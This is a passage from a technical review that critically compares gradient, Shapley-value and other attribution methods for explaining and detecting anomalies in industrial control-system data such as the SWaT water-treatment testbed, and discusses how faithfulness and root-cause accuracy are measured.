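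Another reply is that attributions are meant for a different question. Integrated gradients and SHAP divide up the difference between an alarm and a baseline, which is often what an engineer wants to know. The theorem applies only if the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, so it does not cover whether the alarm would stop if the first sensor returned to its baseline value. But an engineer can test that directly with subtractive occlusion, which takes one extra run of the detector. A more elaborate attribution would have to offer something else, such as a fair way to divide an effect between interacting sensors.

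*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result, which holds for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It concludes that attributing the output to groups of features can succeed where attributing it to single features fails. Sensors in a plant are often strongly correlated, so this supports grouping them by process stage, as Franco de la Peña and colleagues did. The drawback is that an operator learns which stage to inspect but not which sensor.

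Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To check the attributions in their experiments, they moved one feature through 20 values spread on both sides of its present value and recorded the output. Doing this for all 51 inputs of a SWaT detector would take 1,020 runs for a single moment. In the three-sensor example, a fine enough sweep would find the same single-sensor corrections as fault reconstruction. Like fault reconstruction, it would handle simultaneous faults poorly, and testing every pair of inputs on the same grid would take 510,000 runs.

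## Using gradients, perturbations and attributions to detect anomalies

Some researchers use gradients, perturbations and attributions to detect anomalies instead of explaining alarms. They expect an abnormal input to affect the model in an unusual way even when its reconstruction error looks normal. These methods take extra computation, so they are only worth using if they detect more anomalies than the reconstruction error the detector already computes.

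For a PCA detector, the two simplest candidates for an anomaly score are the length of the gradient with respect to the readings and the distance to the control limit. Both rise with the SPE, so with a matching threshold they raise the same alarms as the SPE. Any improvement has to come from a non-linear model or a different gradient.

Most of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

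### Gradients of the weights

A saliency map uses the gradient with respect to the readings. *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, which training normally uses to update them. A trained autoencoder should need only a small update to reproduce a familiar input, but a larger or unusual one to reproduce an unfamiliar input. For example, an autoencoder trained only on images of the digit 0 can reproduce the curves of a 5, but its weights would have to change for it to reproduce the straight strokes.

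Their method, GradCon, uses the direction of the update. During training, it keeps a running average of the gradient in each decoder layer and rewards new gradients for pointing the same way:

L_grad = −(average over decoder layers of the cosine between the running average and the current gradient)

An input whose gradient points elsewhere has a high L_grad, which GradCon adds to the reconstruction error:

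score = reconstruction error + 0.12 · L_grad

Kwon and colleagues trained autoencoders on one class of small photographs at a time, such as aeroplanes, and tested whether they flagged the other nine classes. Averaged over the ten classes, an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.564, L_grad alone 0.661 and the combined score 0.664. L_grad was clearly better than the reconstruction error, but that was a weak baseline, since guessing would score 0.5. More than half of the gain came from cars and trucks, where the reconstruction error did worse than guessing. On birds, cats and dogs, the reconstruction error did slightly better than L_grad.

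The three-sensor detector shows what the length of a weight gradient measures. Its encoder compresses the readings to a single number z, and its decoder expands z again. The gradient with respect to the decoder's weights has length

2 · ‖r‖ · |z|

For the reading (13, 10, 10), z is about 19 and the gradient's length is about 93. If the plant runs at 20, the same fault gives (23, 20, 20) and a gradient length of about 178, although the SPE is 6 both times. If engineers first centre the readings on zero, the reading (2, −1, −1) also has an SPE of 6, but z and the gradient are both zero, so a detector that relied on the gradient's length alone would miss the fault.

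### Gradient scores on plant data

*Channel-wise Influence* (Wang, Xie and Chen, 2024) tests weight gradients on plant data and compares them with the reconstruction or prediction error of the same networks. It computes a separate gradient for each sensor's error, squares the gradient's length and uses the largest result as the anomaly score. The table gives F1 in per cent for a small recurrent network (GCN-LSTM) and a transformer (iTransformer). SMD contains server measurements, and SMAP and MSL contain spacecraft telemetry.

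| Dataset | PCA error | GCN-LSTM, error | GCN-LSTM, gradient | iTransformer, error | iTransformer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 83.3 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| WADI | 50.1 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| SMD | 57.2 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 59.1 |
| SMAP | 39.2 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 46.3 |
| MSL | 42.6 | 46.3 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 46.1 |

The gradient helped most on SMAP and made almost no difference on SWaT. On both water datasets, plain PCA error beat the recurrent network with gradients and came within a point of the transformer with gradients. An engineer at a water plant would therefore gain very little from using a neural network with gradients instead of PCA.

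Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to gradient information from different layers, but they also found that the last layer's gradients are sufficient. If that layer is linear and the loss is the squared error, the squared gradient for a sensor is

4 · (squared error of the sensor) · (squared length of the features entering the layer)

The score is then the original reconstruction error multiplied by a weight, which may not improve detection. Normal inputs to image classifiers tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) improves a PCA detector by dividing the error by the length of the feature vector instead.

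*Forecasting the Past* (2026) applies gradient scores to predicted vehicle paths. It trains a decoder to forecast the past part of each path and uses the length of the gradient at the decoder's last layer as the score. With a linear last layer and a squared error, that gradient would again be the forecasting error times a constant.

Liu, Gao and Jiao (2025), in *GCAD*, return to gradients with respect to the readings, but arrange them as a map of which sensors help to predict which others. This relation is called Granger causality, and it concerns prediction, not physical cause. For each pair of sensors, they add up over the recent window

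a_ij = Σ |∂(ŷ_j − y_j)² / ∂x_i|

where ŷ_j is the forecast for sensor j and y_j the measured value. They subtract the influence in the opposite direction, a_ji, keep only positive results and drop the smallest. The anomaly score is the relative difference between this map and the average map from normal operation, with extra weight on each sensor's influence on itself.

GCAD had the best result in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. Its AUROC on SWaT was 0.869, compared with 0.849 for the best of six rival methods, and fell to 0.848 when Liu and colleagues removed the Granger-causality part. The rivals use other networks, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gradients detect anomalies better than the same forecaster's plain prediction error. The method may not be detecting changed relations between sensors, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the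 error. In a linear forecaster, the error is the only part of the gradient that changes, so the map can differ from normal only because the prediction errors differ. In a non-linear forecaster, a sensor's influence on the forecast can change too, but Liu and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

Another example uses a SWaT attack that shut down two dosing pumps in the second stage. The most affected sensor was AIT501, a water-quality sensor in the fifth stage. The map correctly indicated that something was wrong, but an operator who followed it would have started looking three stages downstream of the attack.

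### Two opposite explanations for one score

Gradient scores for classifiers have a similar history. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, which compares the class probabilities with a uniform distribution and measures the gradient of the difference. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out that two groups had justified nearly the same score with opposite predictions. One group expected larger gradients from unfamiliar inputs because the network would have to learn new features, while the group that developed GradNorm expected them from familiar inputs because the network is more confident about those.

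For the last layer, the score splits into two factors that need no gradient calculation:

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_k |1/C − p_k|

Here h is the list of features entering the layer, p_k is the probability of class k, and C is the number of classes. Igoe and colleagues tested the score on six pairings of three image datasets. GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.906 with the last layer's gradients and 0.892 with the whole network's. The second factor alone averaged 0.935. The results varied between pairings by more than these gaps, so the ranking is not firm, but the gradients were evidently unnecessary. The lower AUROC with the whole network's gradients is also evidence against the idea that the score measures how much the network would have to learn.

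### Small perturbations and the distance to the boundary

Another way to test an input is to change it slightly and see how the model responds. ODIN, a 2018 method for image classifiers, moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class. This probability tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate. ODIN also divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, to make the probabilities less extreme.

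In a PCA detector, a step of length s down the gradient changes the score from SPE to (√SPE − s)². The response depends only on the SPE, so ODIN's perturbation could help only with a non-linear detector. The step size also matters. *Utilizing the Score of Data Distribution for Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector for images that record many wavelengths at each pixel, whose performance was stable for perturbation settings from 0.01 to 0.1 but much worse at 0.2. A plant with no recorded faults has no fault data for tuning such a setting.

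*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) estimates the distance to a classifier's decision boundary instead of taking a step. It divides the margin by the length of the margin's gradient, which gives the exact distance for a linear classifier. The margin is the highest logit minus the average of the next four, and the gradient is taken with respect to the network's late internal features. A short distance counts as evidence of an anomaly. TriScore combines this distance with a measure of the overall size of the logits and a check on whether flipping or cropping the image changes the prediction. It sets the scale of each signal using only normal images.

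TriScore had the highest average AUROC among 15 comparable methods on images altered by ten kinds of adversarial attack. This held for all four networks tested, and TriScore ranked first in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and network. Gursoy and Mansard describe it only as competitive on ordinary unfamiliar images. The attacks did not target TriScore itself, and an attacker who knew about it could try to keep all three signals normal.

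None of the comparisons included an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the method needs class logits, which anomaly detectors lack. It could be applied to a fault classifier, but someone would have to find changes to plant data that preserve what the data represents, as mirroring does for a photograph of an object. Playing a pump's recording backwards, for example, may produce a physically impossible signal. The estimated distance also depends on how the network represents its features, as Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge, so two networks that make identical decisions can give different distances.

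### Unusual attributions as a sign of tampering

A tampered input that looks normal can still produce an abnormal explanation of the model's decision. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) tried to use these explanations to detect adversarial images. They computed a SHAP value for each pair of a class and a neuron in the layer before the output, and used these values as the image's signature. Their network for small photographs had 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each signature contained 640 numbers. They then trained a second network to distinguish the signatures of normal images from those of attacked ones. In one example, an attack made the classifier mistake a car for a cat, and the signature contained parts typical of both.

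The AUROC was 0.966 for small photographs and 0.967 for handwritten digits. It was 0.965 and 0.973 when the detector faced kinds of attack that were left out of its training. The detector therefore generalises well across known attack methods, but it needs thousands of attacked examples. Fidel and colleagues did not test reconstruction error, and they left attacks designed to evade the detector for future work.

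They also did not test the 64 neuron activations on their own, which would have been the more informative comparison. SHAP computes its values from these activations whether it explains the logits or the probabilities. For logits, each value is just a weight multiplied by the neuron's distance from its average activation. A detector could receive the activations directly and lose no information, so the result does not show that SHAP contributed anything.

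Jemaa and colleagues use formal explanations to detect altered network-traffic records. For each class, their tool collects the features that appear in the minimal sufficient sets of the training records and finds the typical range of each feature. It then explains a new record and calculates

score = (important features that are unexpected or out of range) / (all important features)

If a record has four important features and one is outside its range, the score is 0.25. The method flagged 1,731 (61%) of the 2,821 altered records that had changed the classifier's decision. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flags 61% of all traffic at random would do equally well on this measure. Without that rate, or a comparison with a simpler detector such as reconstruction error, the figure is weak evidence of how useful the method is.

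### Why good detection does not validate an attribution

If a software error swapped the names of the first two sensors in every attribution, the gradient for the three-sensor alarm would change from (4, −2, −2) to (−2, 4, −2). Its length would stay the same, so a detector based on that length would raise the same alarms, but the largest entry would now be assigned to a healthy sensor. A trained detector like the one Fidel and colleagues used would not expose the error either, because the network could learn just as well from signatures that had all been shuffled in the same way before training.

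Detection requires only that some number tends to differ between normal and abnormal inputs. A faithful attribution must also assign the right amount to each input feature, which AUROC does not measure. Conversely, an attribution may identify the manipulated sensor in an attack that the detector misses, as the small early error on AIT504 suggests.

A better test is to change what the explanation identifies and see whether the score responds as predicted.

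### Editing features inside a defect detector

De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, make such changes in PatchCore, a detector of visual defects. PatchCore divides a photograph into patches, converts each into a list of numbers and measures the distance to the most similar patch from normal images. De Santis and colleagues take the difference r between the two patches and split it:

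r = Wh + e

A sparse autoencoder learns 64 patterns, W, for each product. It describes each difference using at most four of these patterns per patch, with strengths h. The leftover e is the part of the difference that those patterns don't capture.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images, then looks at examples of each pattern, describes the pattern and labels it as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain. One anomaly pattern was an upside-down packet label, and one distractor was glare on a can. The method sets the strengths of distractors to zero, multiplies those of anomalies by up to five, adds the leftover back and runs PatchCore again.

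The table compares this with random edits and with labels based only on how well each pattern separated good from defective images in a small calibration set. All figures are AUROC. The last two rows come from RobustAD, a dataset with real changes in lighting, position and background.

| Test images | Original | Random edits | Labels from calibration scores | Labels from language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
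| 40 product categories | 0.872 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| Same categories, artificially degraded | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| RobustAD, original conditions | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.906 |
| RobustAD, changed conditions | 0.607 | 0.606 | 0.564 | 0.660 |

The language model's labels helped most under changed conditions, in which labels from calibration scores made the detector worse. Under RobustAD's original conditions, random edits produced about half of the improvement, so a higher AUROC alone would have been poor evidence that the labels were right.

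De Santis and colleagues therefore also edited one pattern at a time. Across 43 categories, suppressing anomaly patterns lowered the scores of defective images more than those of normal ones, and amplifying them had the opposite effect. For distractors, they found no significant difference between the two groups. These results are direct evidence that the labels match the detector's behaviour on average, but they don't show that any particular label is correct. Two other language models gave the same label as GPT-5.6 Sol in 81% and 70% of cases, and edits based on their labels also improved detection.

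The patterns also leave out much of what PatchCore uses. When De Santis and colleagues discarded everything the patterns captured and kept only the rest, the AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.870. The descriptions cover patterns that affect the score, but the detector performs almost as well without them.

They repeated the experiment on five categories with FRE, a detector based on reconstruction error. Editing raised its AUROC from 0.848 to 0.868 on the original images but made almost no difference on degraded ones. PatchCore scored 0.897 on the same categories without editing, so switching to PatchCore helped more than editing FRE. The edits require photographs of real defects for calibration, typically about ten per category, which a new production line may not have.

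## Experiments in which the faulty component is known

An experimenter can test an explanation directly by overwriting a sensor's reading, forcing a valve open or simulating a fault, waiting for the alarm, and checking where the attribution ranks the responsible component. This measures how accurately the attribution identifies the root cause, not how faithfully it describes the model. If the component ranks low, the attribution may have misdescribed the model, or it may have correctly described a model that was reacting to something else.

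Some early tests used artificial data. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated time series in which only certain variables carried a signal, and only at certain times. When they trained several kinds of network on these series, saliency methods generally failed to identify which variables mattered at which times. Results improved when the researchers scored each moment first and then each variable within it. A network that classifies such data accurately must be using the planted signal, so a saliency map that misses the signal is probably also wrong about the network. This inference is weaker in a plant, where one fault disturbs many sensors and a detector can react to any of them.

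Exathlon, a benchmark from the same year, applied LIME and EXstream to anomaly detectors such as autoencoders. EXstream ranks variables by how far they deviate. Franco de la Peña and colleagues object that Exathlon's explanations do not help anyone make a targeted repair.

Early tests on control systems were small. Fung and colleagues found only two earlier studies that scored attributions numerically. In one, the attacked component was among the few with the largest errors in eight of ten SWaT attacks. The other study covered two attacks.

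### 156 manipulations in three plants

Fung and colleagues tested 156 manipulations in SWaT, WADI and their modified Tennessee Eastman simulator. They trained five detectors. Three are neural networks that forecast all the readings together, one convolutional (CNN) and two recurrent (GRU and LSTM). The other two, AR and PASAD, are statistical methods that model each sensor or actuator separately.

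For every manipulation that a detector caught, they ranked all the sensors and actuators by attribution and noted the place of the manipulated one. Their measure is

AvgRank = average of (place of the manipulated component / number of components)

Lower scores are better. On SWaT, which has 51 components, ranking the faulty component first gives a score of 0.02 and ranking it tenth gives 0.20, while a random order would average about 0.51. The table shows the results of ranking components by raw error at the moment of the alarm.

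| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | Ranked in top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the CNN, the component with the largest error was the wrong one in 61% of cases. These percentages also exclude manipulations that raised no alarm. The CNN detected the manipulation and ranked its target first for 40 of the 156 manipulations (26%).

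AR and PASAD caught the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the detectors ignore relations between components. When an attacker falsifies a tank level and a pump responds, a detector that models the pump by itself flags the pump's behavior as unusual but doesn't connect it to the tank level.

The GRU has the best AvgRank partly because it detected only 20 of the 43 manipulations on SWaT. Raw errors were much less accurate for manipulations that a detector missed, so AvgRank can improve when a detector fails on the hard cases. AvgRank also depends more on avoiding very low ranks than on getting first place right, which is how the CNN can have the most correct first places but the worst AvgRank of the three networks.

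### When to compute the explanation

For the three networks, Fung and colleagues compared raw error with the gradient multiplied by the input, SHAP and LEMNA. They had chosen these three methods using a simplified benchmark that shifted one component's history by two standard deviations in a window with no other error. For the CNN on SWaT, the shifted component ranked 2.6 on average with either the gradient method or SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA, and 16.4 with raw error.

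Raw error did best on the attacks and simulated faults. A likely reason is that an attack on a sensor falsifies the new reading as well as the history that the model reads. The detector compares the new reading with the forecast, so raw error picks up the false value directly. The benchmark changed only the history and left the new reading normal.

The next table gives the range of AvgRank across the three networks. In the first column of results, the input is the 50 readings before the alarm. In the other two columns, the input window starts exactly when the manipulation starts.

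| Method | Window before the alarm | Window from the start, detected | Window from the start, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.14–0.19 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22–0.26 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.18–0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.19–0.22 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.17–0.20 |
| LEMNA | 0.24–0.25 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.11–0.14 |

LEMNA went from worst or nearly worst to best when the window began with the manipulation. An operator can't use this window during an attack, because nobody knows when the attack began. Fung and colleagues therefore call it the "best-guess" timing and recommend using attributions to investigate after the event, when an engineer can try several starting points on stored data.

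Surprisingly, LEMNA located manipulations that the detector had missed almost as well as those it had caught (last column). The model's forecasts evidently contained information about the missed manipulations that the total error did not reflect. To use that information, however, an engineer would need some other reason to examine that moment, because every attribution method ranks some component first even when nothing is wrong.

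Splitting the CNN's alarms by how long they took to appear shows where the timing problem occurs. The figures are AvgRank values for explanations computed when the alarm was raised.

| Method | Alarm within 50 time steps (52 cases) | After 50–99 steps (10 cases) | After 100 or more (41 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.095 |
| Gradient × input | 0.304 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.279 | 0.113 | 0.182 |
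| LEMNA | 0.388 | 0.122 | 0.096 |

Early alarms are the main problem, because the input window then consists mostly of readings from before the manipulation. Fung and colleagues also consider late alarms a problem, because by then the manipulation has disturbed other components, as in the attack on AIT504. The gradient method and SHAP do get worse in late alarms, but raw error was most accurate there, and LEMNA did better than in the middle group. The columns contain different manipulations, so they do not show how one explanation changes over time. Even so, the figures support the precaution of recomputing the explanation after an early alarm, once the window has filled with new readings.

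### Manipulations that are hard to trace

Larger manipulations were easier to trace with every method. The correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of a manipulation's size was between −0.21 and −0.61. Fung and colleagues measured size in standard deviations from the component's normal average, and it ranged from 0.06 to 91. Operators also need the least help with large manipulations, since a reading dozens of standard deviations from normal is obvious on a chart.

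The type of component made a large difference too. These are the CNN's results with the window starting at the manipulation.

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off or other categorical actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Gradient × input | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Every method performed poorly on categorical actuators, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Fung and colleagues think this happens because the methods treat the valve's state as an ordinary number. A gradient describes the effect of opening the valve slightly, which this valve can't do.

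The gap between continuous and categorical actuators may be partly due to differences between the plants. Most of the continuous actuators come from the Tennessee Eastman simulation, which is an easier test, while SWaT's pumps and valves are categorical.

The same problem affects the result for attacks on several components at once. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN was 0.070 when the attacker changed one component and 0.252 when they changed more than one. The simulated manipulations all had a single target, so every case with several targets came from the two water systems. A decline is still plausible, because LEMNA explains only the component with the highest error, which may reveal little about a second target.

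Most attacks in SWaT and WADI replace a reading with a constant value. Fung and colleagues used the simulator to try two subtler ways of reaching the same value. One adds a fixed offset, which keeps the sensor's natural noise, and the other moves the reading gradually in a straight line. They compared the five sensors for which all three networks detected every version of the attack. The table shows the CNN's results, and its last four columns give each method's AvgRank at the alarm.

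| Manipulation | Delay before the alarm | Raw error | Gradient × input | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 200 s | 0.075 | 0.287 | 0.223 | 0.117 |
| Fixed offset | 694 s | 0.140 | 0.536 | 0.415 | 0.423 |
| Gradual change | 1,232 s | 0.147 | 0.619 | 0.362 | 0.551 |

For gradual changes, the gradient method and LEMNA did worse than a random order would on average, while raw error did much better. Five sensors are too few for a firm estimate, but the result matters because worn sensors often drift this way without an attack. A method that does well on the public attack recordings may therefore do badly on ordinary maintenance problems.

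### An ensemble of attributions

Raw error was the most accurate method at the moment of the alarm, and it did much better on sensors than on actuators. LEMNA was the most accurate with a well-placed window, and all three alternatives beat raw error on continuous actuators. Fung and colleagues therefore combined raw error with two of them. After scaling each attribution, they calculated

sensor: raw error + gradient × input + LEMNA

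actuator: raw error + β · (gradient × input + LEMNA)

A β above 1 gives the model-based attributions more weight for actuators. The best β for the CNN was between 1.5 and 3.25, depending on the dataset and timing. The ensemble had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most moments, whether time was measured from the start of the manipulation or from the alarm. The best practical setting used a β of 2.5 and computed the attribution 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

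They selected β and the delay on the same manipulations that they used to evaluate the ensemble, so the gain at a new plant is likely to be smaller. The delay is the easier part to adopt because it takes less than a minute and doesn't require knowing when the fault began.

### ABIGX on process faults and wafer maps

When researchers overwrite a sensor's readings, they know which sensor is faulty. Zhuo and colleagues tested ABIGX, which applies integrated gradients starting from a repaired reading, on 14 of the standard Tennessee Eastman faults. These faults disturb the process itself, so the researchers had to use textbook descriptions and earlier studies to decide which of 33 variables counted as the root cause. For fault 14, a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling system, they chose the valve signal and two temperatures, although the temperatures are arguably consequences of the fault.

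They measured root-cause accuracy with an AUC, the probability that a root-cause variable has a higher attribution than a variable that is not a root cause. They also tested how well each attribution matched the model with an addition test, which starts from a normal reading and inserts the faulty values one variable at a time, beginning with the highest-ranked variable. The sooner the anomaly score rises, the higher the test result. A third experiment used maps of semiconductor wafers, in which a network had to recognise patterns of defective chips, such as a scratch. The root cause was the set of pixels that formed the pattern.

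| Method | TEP autoencoder: root-cause AUC | TEP autoencoder: addition test | TEP fault classifier: root-cause AUC | Wafer classifier: root-cause AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.382 | 0.922 | 0.557 | 0.839 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.478 | 0.903 | 0.584 | – |
| Contribution plot | 0.326 | 0.896 | – | – |
| Plain gradient | 0.470 | 0.897 | 0.573 | 0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.913 | 0.415 | 0.814 |

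On the autoencoder, ABIGX matched the model best, but the plain gradient was better at finding the root cause. However, the differences in the addition test were small.

All five AUCs for the autoencoder are below 0.5, the expected value for random attributions. Whether this means the methods are worse than guessing depends on two details that Zhuo and colleagues do not give. The first is whether they ranked attributions by absolute value or kept the signs. If the first sensor in the three-sensor detector reads 3 too low, the gradient is (−4, 2, 2), so the faulty sensor ranks first by absolute value but last with signs. The second is how they averaged. If they pooled all the alarms before computing the AUC, healthy variables in a severe fault could outrank the root cause of a mild one, even if the ranking within each alarm was good.

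The signs of the scores can't explain the contribution plot's AUC of 0.326, because squared errors are never negative, but pooling scores across alarms might. If the AUC was instead computed separately for each alarm, the root-cause variables typically had smaller errors than the others. Controllers could cause this by moving the disturbance into other variables.

The classifier results also conflict with the theory of smearing. In the simplified problem with ten fault types, integrated gradients smeared far less than the plain gradient, but on the Tennessee Eastman classifier the plain gradient was better at finding the root cause, 0.573 to 0.415. The simplified problem had no controllers, and each fault raised only its own variable.

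The ranking of the methods changed again on the wafer maps, where ABIGX and integrated gradients did well and the plain gradient did poorly. A scratch on a wafer map is visible in the input where it occurred, and nothing compensates for it or spreads it to other pixels, so an explanation that matches the model is also likely to mark the right place. Success on images of defects is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed on sensor readings from a controlled process.

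In the tests by Fung and colleagues, raw error was the best method at the moment of the alarm, but here it was the worst. The two studies used different detectors and different kinds of fault. A falsified sensor's reading differs from its own forecast, so raw error identifies the sensor directly. A process disturbance may produce its largest error in a variable that an engineer would not call the cause. The best method may therefore depend on whether a plant's faults are likely to be in its instruments or its processes.

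### ShaTS and conditional attribution on SWaT

Three methods published since 2025 report much better results on SWaT than the 2024 experiments, but each team tested its method under different conditions.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained a detector that caught 21 of the 28 attacks in their test data. ShaTS, their grouped version of Shapley values, ranked an attacked component first in 14 of the 21. KernelSHAP, run on the same detector with the same background data, did so in 6. ShaTS ranked an attacked stage of the plant first in 19 of the 21, and KernelSHAP in 8. If an attack had several targets, ranking any one of them first counted as correct.

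They trained their detector on labelled attacks. They cut the SWaT recording into segments of 1,000 seconds and used the first 80% of each for training and validation and the rest for testing, with short gaps between the parts. Data from the same attack could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. Such a detector can learn which component reveals a particular attack, and an explanation of its alarm is likely to identify that component. The result provides little evidence about a detector trained only on normal operation and tested on a new fault.

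ShaTS also sometimes assigned most of the attribution to the wrong component. In one attack on a tank-level sensor, a pump and a valve, it assigned 91.6% to a different pump in the same stage and 2.8% to the pump the attackers had manipulated.

Mishra and colleagues trained their detectors on normal data only, which is closer to how a plant would use them. They measured top-3 recall, the share of attacked components that appear among the three highest attributions, averaged over attacks. Conditional attribution scored 0.537 with the variational autoencoder and 0.481 with UMAP, against 0.393 for ShaTS. Both variants beat ShaTS with all five detector types they tried.

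Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With the variational autoencoder, the method found every attacked component in 17 of 36 attacks, some but not all in 5, and none in 14. The UMAP variant also found none in 14 attacks, 10 of which were the same as with the autoencoder. One of these 10 was an attack on AIT504. In the tests by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, ShaTS had assigned 91.7% of the attribution to AIT504, perhaps because their detector was trained on labelled attacks.

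Mishra and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, the share of total attribution that goes to correctly ranked components. Conditional attribution scored 0.245 and ShaTS scored 0.122. Even the better method therefore gave most of its attribution to components that had not been attacked, or to attacked components that it ranked too low to count. Accuracy fell as the detector's window grew. With the variational autoencoder, top-3 recall was 0.592 for windows of 5 readings, 0.537 for 50 and 0.287 for 500.

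On MSDS, a dataset from a distributed computing system, the two variants reached 0.948 and 0.956, and ShaTS reached 0.915. MSDS has only ten variables, so picking three at random would find 30% of the causes, and every method scores 1.000 when allowed ten guesses.

### A causal digital twin

Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, report the highest accuracy. Their system does not explain an ordinary detector. It builds a model of which variables in the plant influence which others and raises alarms when one of these relations breaks. An algorithm selects up to ten likely causes for each variable from recorded data, tests which of them have a direct influence, and applies rules from physics and control logic. For SWaT, the result is a graph with 127 links between 51 variables. The system then fits an equation that predicts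 each variable V_i from its direct causes, and computes

score_i = |measured V_i − V_i predicted from its direct causes| / (usual spread of V_i)

This could reduce the confusion between causes and symptoms. Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank level and a pump responds as it always does to that level. The pump's equation still holds, so its score stays low, but the tank level no longer matches the flows into and out of the tank. To rank possible causes, the system estimates how much the plant's overall score would change if each variable went from its abnormal value to a normal one.

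Across the control-system testbeds SWaT, WADI and HAI, the top-ranked variable was correct in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for integrated gradients, 45.2% for SHAP and 41.8% for LIME. On SWaT, accuracy was 89% for single-point attacks and 68% for stealthy ones.

These results depend on the graph being right. Homaei and colleagues report that 90.8% of the SWaT links they could check agree with known physical relations, partly because the algorithm applies physical rules while building the graph. They also tested the algorithm on artificial systems with known links, and it recovered most of the structure. The researchers accept that unmeasured influences in a real plant can create false links and that an expert needs to review the graph.

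### Why the results do not form a ranking

In each of these three studies, the figure for SHAP comes from the team that proposed the competing method.

| Method | Test data | Measure | Result | SHAP in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShaTS | SWaT, 21 detected attacks | An attacked component ranked first | 67% | 29% |
| Conditional attribution | SWaT, 36 attacks | Attacked components in the top three | 54% | 5.5% |
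| Causal digital twin | SWaT, WADI and HAI | Top-ranked variable correct | 78% | 45% |

SHAP's results vary too much for a reader to compare the methods across rows. Homaei and colleagues report that SHAP had the correct variable among its top three in 68.7% of cases, while Mishra and colleagues report 5.5% for a similar measure on SWaT, where choosing three of the 51 components at random would give 5.9%. Mishra and colleagues' KernelSHAP result on MSDS, 31%, is also close to chance. Because SHAP did no better than chance on these two datasets, outperforming it there is weak evidence that another method works well. SHAP may have used too few samples for its 2,550 inputs on SWaT, or unsuitable replacement values.

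Mishra and colleagues also list results for four causal methods, two of which never placed an attacked SWaT component in the top three. They do not say whether they ran these methods themselves or took the figures from elsewhere.

None of the three studies includes raw error, which was the most accurate single method at the moment of the alarm in the 2024 experiments. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the new methods rather than easier conditions until someone runs raw error on the same detectors and attacks.

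The studies disagree about which component counts as the correct answer. Homaei and colleagues name LIT101, a tank-level sensor, as the target of the first SWaT attack, and they present the case as a success because their system blamed that sensor. Mishra and colleagues list the target as MV101, a valve in the same stage, as do Franco de la Peña and colleagues. ShaTS also ranked LIT101 first for this attack, but its result was counted as a mistake. Homaei and colleagues give a second detailed example, attack 15, in which their system traced a chain of effects through several stages. That number does not appear among the 36 attacks for which Mishra and colleagues publish individual results. Anyone repeating these comparisons should first publish the list of attacks and the component counted as correct for each.

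## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Faithfulness tests change the input and check whether the model responds as the attribution implies, or change the model and check whether the attribution changes too. Unlike in experiments with a known fault, an engineer does not need to know which component failed or have a list of attacks, and so could run these tests on any detector. But the results depend heavily on how the engineer changes the input or model.

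### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the tester ranks the features by attribution, replaces the top feature with a neutral value, runs the model again, records the output, and continues down the ranking. If the ranking matches the model, the output falls early and the area under the curve of recorded outputs is small. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area indicates a better match. The addition test that Zhuo and colleagues ran on ABIGX was an insertion test.

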